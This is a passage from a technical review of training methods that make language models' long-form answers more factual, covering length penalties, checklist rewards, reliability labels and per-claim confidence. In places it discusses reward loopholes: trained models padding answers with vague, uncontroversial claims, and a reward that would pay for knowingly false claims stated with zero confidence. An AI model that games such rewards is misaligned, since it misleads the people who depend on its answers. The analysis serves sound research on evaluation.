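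Li and colleagues therefore added a length penalty, which is zero up to 850 tokens and then grows steadily to 1 point at 2,048. If the ten obvious truths take up 150 tokens, they add 0.125 to the penalty for an answer already past 850 tokens, which outweighs the points they gain. They add no penalty if the whole answer stays within 850 tokens.

They also added one tenth of the score from a preference-based reward model to keep the text readable, because they trained directly from the base model without the usual penalty for drifting from a starting point. This term can bring in the reward model's biases, but it doesn't seem essential to the results. When they trained a model that already followed instructions, they replaced the term with a drift penalty, and a judge still preferred the trained model's answers on LongFact 97.6% of the time.

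During training, the 14B model's output grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, even though its reasoning became shorter. Li and colleagues attribute the growth to the recall reward. The length penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so it capped length but did little to make ordinary answers concise.

### More claims on some questions, fewer errors on others

The table shows recall and precision for the 14B model. Recall is the ordinary F1@K recall, with K set to 32 for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages, and to 64 for the other two sets. The starting model was fine-tuned on output from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 judged the win rates against this starting model, before reinforcement learning, with no correction for length.

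| Starting model and reward | LongWiki | LongFact | FACTORY (hard) | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before | 66.1%, 43.5% | 61.4%, 68.5% | 23.9%, 30.2% | – |
| Base, full reward | 68.1%, 55.2% | 77.6%, 70.4% | 29.6%, 35.0% | 94.6% |
| Fine-tuned, before | 50.3%, 53.2% | 40.3%, 76.0% | 13.8%, 28.6% | – |
| Fine-tuned, FActScore as reward | 47.2%, 64.7% | 40.6%, 78.0% | 14.3%, 35.1% | 29.6% |
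| Fine-tuned, full reward | 66.3%, 59.7% | 66.8%, 78.3% | 22.1%, 38.3% | 79.3% |

On LongFact, the gain came mostly from making more claims. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the fine-tuned model went from about 26 supported and 8 unsupported claims per answer to about 43 and 12. Around four in five of the added claims were supported, so precision hardly changed while F1@64 rose from 0.507 to 0.692.

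On LongWiki, where the base model was wrong more often, the gain came from better selection of claims. Training cut unsupported claims per answer from about 28 to 18, while supported claims stayed at about 22. These counts are approximate because recall stops rising once an answer has K supported claims. On FActScore's biographies, the same training raised precision from 46.8% to 61.2%.

Li and colleagues report an average F1@32 of 0.651 for the last row on LongWiki, but an average F1 can't exceed the midpoint of average recall and average precision, which here is 0.630. Unless the three averages cover different questions, at least one of them is wrong.

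The ablations, which start from the base model, show what each part of the reward did:

| Weights: recall, listed precision, truthfulness | LongWiki | LongFact | FACTORY | Win rate, FACTORY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8%, 42.4% | 72.9%, 67.2% | 24.3%, 26.6% | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1%, 55.2% | 77.6%, 70.4% | 29.6%, 35.0% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4%, 67.9% | 64.2%, 76.1% | 24.1%, 43.5% | 22.9% |
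| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9%, 72.4% | 63.3%, 79.3% | 24.3%, 49.2% | 15.3% |

When the factual reward used only the checklist, two-thirds of it was for precision on the listed facts, yet overall precision fell slightly on all three benchmarks. That reward did not discourage errors about unlisted facts. When the factual reward used only truthfulness, precision was highest, but recall on LongWiki fell by almost half.

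The judge ranked the models in almost the reverse order of their precision. On FACTORY, it preferred the model with the lowest precision (26.6%) most often and the model with the highest (49.2%) least often, though both had the same recall. The judge may have rewarded longer answers without noticing the errors, or the more precise model may have made safer and less relevant claims, as happened when Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and detail. Li and colleagues don't report enough about the answers to tell which.

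### A reliability label on each step of reasoning

Luo and colleagues use a different method, calibration-aware generation, for models that reason before they answer. The method aims to let a model consider many half-remembered facts while reasoning but leave the doubtful ones out of its answer.

The training examples start from the model's reasoning and answers to 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum. VeriScore checks the claims in each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence is labeled "reliable" if at least a set share of its claims is supported, and "unreliable" otherwise. Sentences with nothing to check get a third label. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer so that its facts rest only on reliable sentences. Its instructions are to "downweight, soften, or omit" anything that depends on unreliable sentences and to add nothing new.

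The model then trains on its original reasoning with labels added, followed by the rewritten answer. After training, it writes the labels itself and needs no search engine or second model.

Luo and colleagues justify the cut-off with the same arithmetic as a fixed penalty for errors. Cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in their tests. A cut-off of 0.4 is quite tolerant, equivalent to deducting two-thirds of a point for an error when a correct statement earns one point.

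The argument doesn't fit exactly, because it concerns the probability that a whole step is correct, while the label uses the share of the step's claims that are supported. If a sentence gives Earhart's birthplace correctly and her birth date wrongly, half of its claims are supported and it counts as reliable. GPT-5 must then treat the whole sentence as correct. This may be one reason rewriting raised the answers' average VeriScore only from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000.

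Smaller models get a second stage, distillation. The small model writes its own reasoning, labels and answers for another 3,000 questions. At each token, training moves its probabilities towards those of a larger model that has already learned the method. Because the small model is trained on its own text, it can learn to correct the mistakes it makes.

### Comparison with abstention and reinforcement learning

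Each cell gives the average F1@K over five sets of prompts, followed by precision and recall in brackets:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 (55.1, 75.0) | 65.6 (60.2, 79.4) | 61.5 (62.9, 67.7) |
| Abstention | 37.9 (40.4, 41.2) | 30.2 (32.5, 32.1) | 24.2 (26.7, 25.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 59.9 (55.5, 73.4) | 65.2 (60.3, 78.0) | 68.0 (63.0, 80.6) |
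| Labels and rewriting | 63.2 (64.1, 68.7) | 69.1 (70.8, 73.1) | 71.8 (70.4, 79.0) |
| With distillation | 66.1 (65.0, 73.1) | 70.6 (69.7, 76.8) | – |

Abstention training teaches a model to refuse questions it would probably get wrong. It scores badly here because a refusal gets zero even if the model knew half of a good answer. Its precision is also low, presumably because refusals count as zero in the precision average, so the table doesn't show that the answers it did give were less accurate.

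Reinforcement learning on VeriScore raised Llama's F1, but precision only rose from 62.9% to 63.0%. The whole gain came from recall, so unsupported claims must have grown about as fast as supported ones. On FACTORY, recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4% while precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. Chen and colleagues had found a large rise in precision using the same kind of reward on the same model. The two studies used different training questions and different underlying models for the grader, but their conflicting results are a reason not to assume that this reward makes a model more selective.

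Labels and rewriting raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points for the three models in the table. Recall fell by about 6 points for the two Qwen models and rose by 11 for Llama. Llama did not reason by default, so Luo and colleagues first trained it to do so. Part of its gain in recall may come from that step.

Distillation mostly improved recall, and precision for Qwen3-8B fell by a point. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, probably has more factual knowledge, so some of the recovered claims may come from the teacher and not just from better use of the student's own knowledge. The results with labels and rewriting alone therefore better test whether a model has learned to state what it knows.

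### Better selection or shorter answers

The biography results are the best evidence that the model learned which claims to leave out. For Qwen3-8B, labels and rewriting raised precision from 30.7% to 45.6%, while recall fell only from 65.2% to 57.9%. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that training removed about eleven unsupported claims for every supported one, compared with about two if claims had been removed at random.

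That calculation could be too generous, because the recall cap can hide lost information. Luo and colleagues set K to the median number of supported claims in the answers of the models they compare, so about half the answers have at least K, and any with more than K can lose some without lowering recall. Suppose K is 30 and an answer shrinks from 60 supported claims out of 80 to 30 out of 35. It loses half its supported claims, but recall stays at 100% and F1@K rises from 0.86 to 0.92.

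The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%. Luo and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as minimal. Recall can't establish that when answers lose more than half their length, but an uncapped count of supported claims would.

A length-matched comparison would also help. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* compares a model trained only on the correct pieces of answers with one trained on answers cut from the end to the same average length. The first model balanced completeness and correctness better, so its benefit came from what it left out and not just from how much.

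Other tests do suggest that the labels matter. Answers grew longer when Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable ones partway through generation, and shorter when they did the reverse, so the labels affected what the model wrote next. Qwen3-14B's average F1 was 67.5 before training. It rose to 68.0 after training on labels without the rewriting, 69.7 after training on the rewritten answers without labels, and 73.1 after training on both together.

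Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to produce both their training labels and their main test results. If its searches tend to miss true but obscure facts, the model learns to leave those facts out and then scores higher on the test for doing so. The comparison with reinforcement learning is fair because it had the same advantage, but the size of the gain may partly reflect a better fit to VeriScore. They also report improvements on PopQA and GPQA, two question-answering tests that don't use VeriScore. Li and colleagues' method has a similar overlap, since they used the same Qwen model to check claims for their training data and their benchmarks.

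Retrieving evidence also improves F1 much more than training a model to select what it states. When Qwen3-8B received retrieved documents, its F1 on biographies rose from 39.9 to 84.4 without any of this training. Adding both training stages raised it to 88.2.

### A confidence and a cost for each claim

Calibration-aware generation labels steps only as reliable or unreliable. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) has the model list its claims with a numerical confidence for each. A developer can then choose a threshold, and the final answer uses only the claims above it.

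The factual reward is the sum over all claims of z − 0.6, where z is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. A right claim adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. Obvious truths would also add 0.4 each, so an answer that isn't relevant enough gets −1 instead of its total.

They first tried to reward accuracy and calibration together, by giving each claim

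z + 1 − (z − p)² − 0.6,

where p is the stated confidence. About 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. This isn't surprising. If 84% of claims are right, a model that always states 95% loses only 0.01 points per claim compared with one that always states 84%, whereas replacing a wrong claim with a right one can gain a full point. Training therefore mostly taught the model which claims to make.

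The combined reward also removes the break-even point, the probability of being right below which a claim would lower the expected reward. A claim with probability p of being right, stated with honest confidence, earns 0.4 + p² on average, which is always positive. Even a claim that the model knows is false earns 0.4 if it comes with a confidence of zero. The model doesn't appear to have exploited this in the published results, since 84% of its claims were right.

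Liu and Wang got better results by training for the two goals separately. They used DPO on pairs with the same claims but different confidences, then reinforcement learning that left the confidence tokens alone. On LongFact, 90.2% of the model's claims were correct, compared with 79.4% for the model that Chen and colleagues trained. The comparison isn't exact, because the grader used the model's own list of claims instead of extracting them from its prose. A correct claim still had higher confidence than a wrong one only 67% of the time, so a confidence threshold would remove many correct claims along with the wrong ones.

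### Choosing claims and choosing how precisely to state them

None of these methods directly rewards calibrated specificity, though the checklist comes close. Suppose the checklist includes a person's exact birth date, and a model is 95% sure of the year but less sure of the day. The checker is told to treat a fact as missing if the answer omits some of its core information, so the year alone probably earns no recall, while a wrong date counts as a contradiction.

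If the answer has 30 claims and already covers six of eleven listed facts without contradicting any, giving the exact date has a higher expected reward than giving only the year, provided the model is at least 69% sure of the date. Below 69%, giving only the year has the higher expected reward. This is desirable, but it applies only to facts that the base model has already stated correctly in a sample. For any other fact, the choice affects only the truthfulness term, and the vaguer claim always scores at least as well.

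A published example shows both effects. Asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave her birth date as 18 April 1978. After training, it gave the correct date, 3 February 1978, so it evidently could have produced that date before. But the longer answer also says that she "faces criticism from some quarters" and collaborates with international legal bodies. Few people would dispute these claims, and they tell the reader little.

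In calibration-aware generation, the instruction to soften doubtful content allows GPT-5 to make a claim less specific, but Luo and colleagues don't report how often it did so. The labels give GPT-5 little help in choosing a less specific claim. If a sentence contains only a wrong birth date, VeriScore marks it unreliable without checking whether the year alone was right. GPT-5 is not allowed to base a fact on an unreliable sentence, so the safest rewrite omits the date. The ladders that Goren and colleagues used would have kept a correct year.

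The results therefore show that training can improve which claims a model makes, but not that it improves how specifically the model states them. Researchers could test this using facts that a model knows only roughly, such as the year of a birth but not the day, and counting how often it gives the exact date, only the year, or no answer before and after training. A model that had only learned to choose claims would more often give no answer, while one that had learned to match its level of detail to its knowledge would give only the year.
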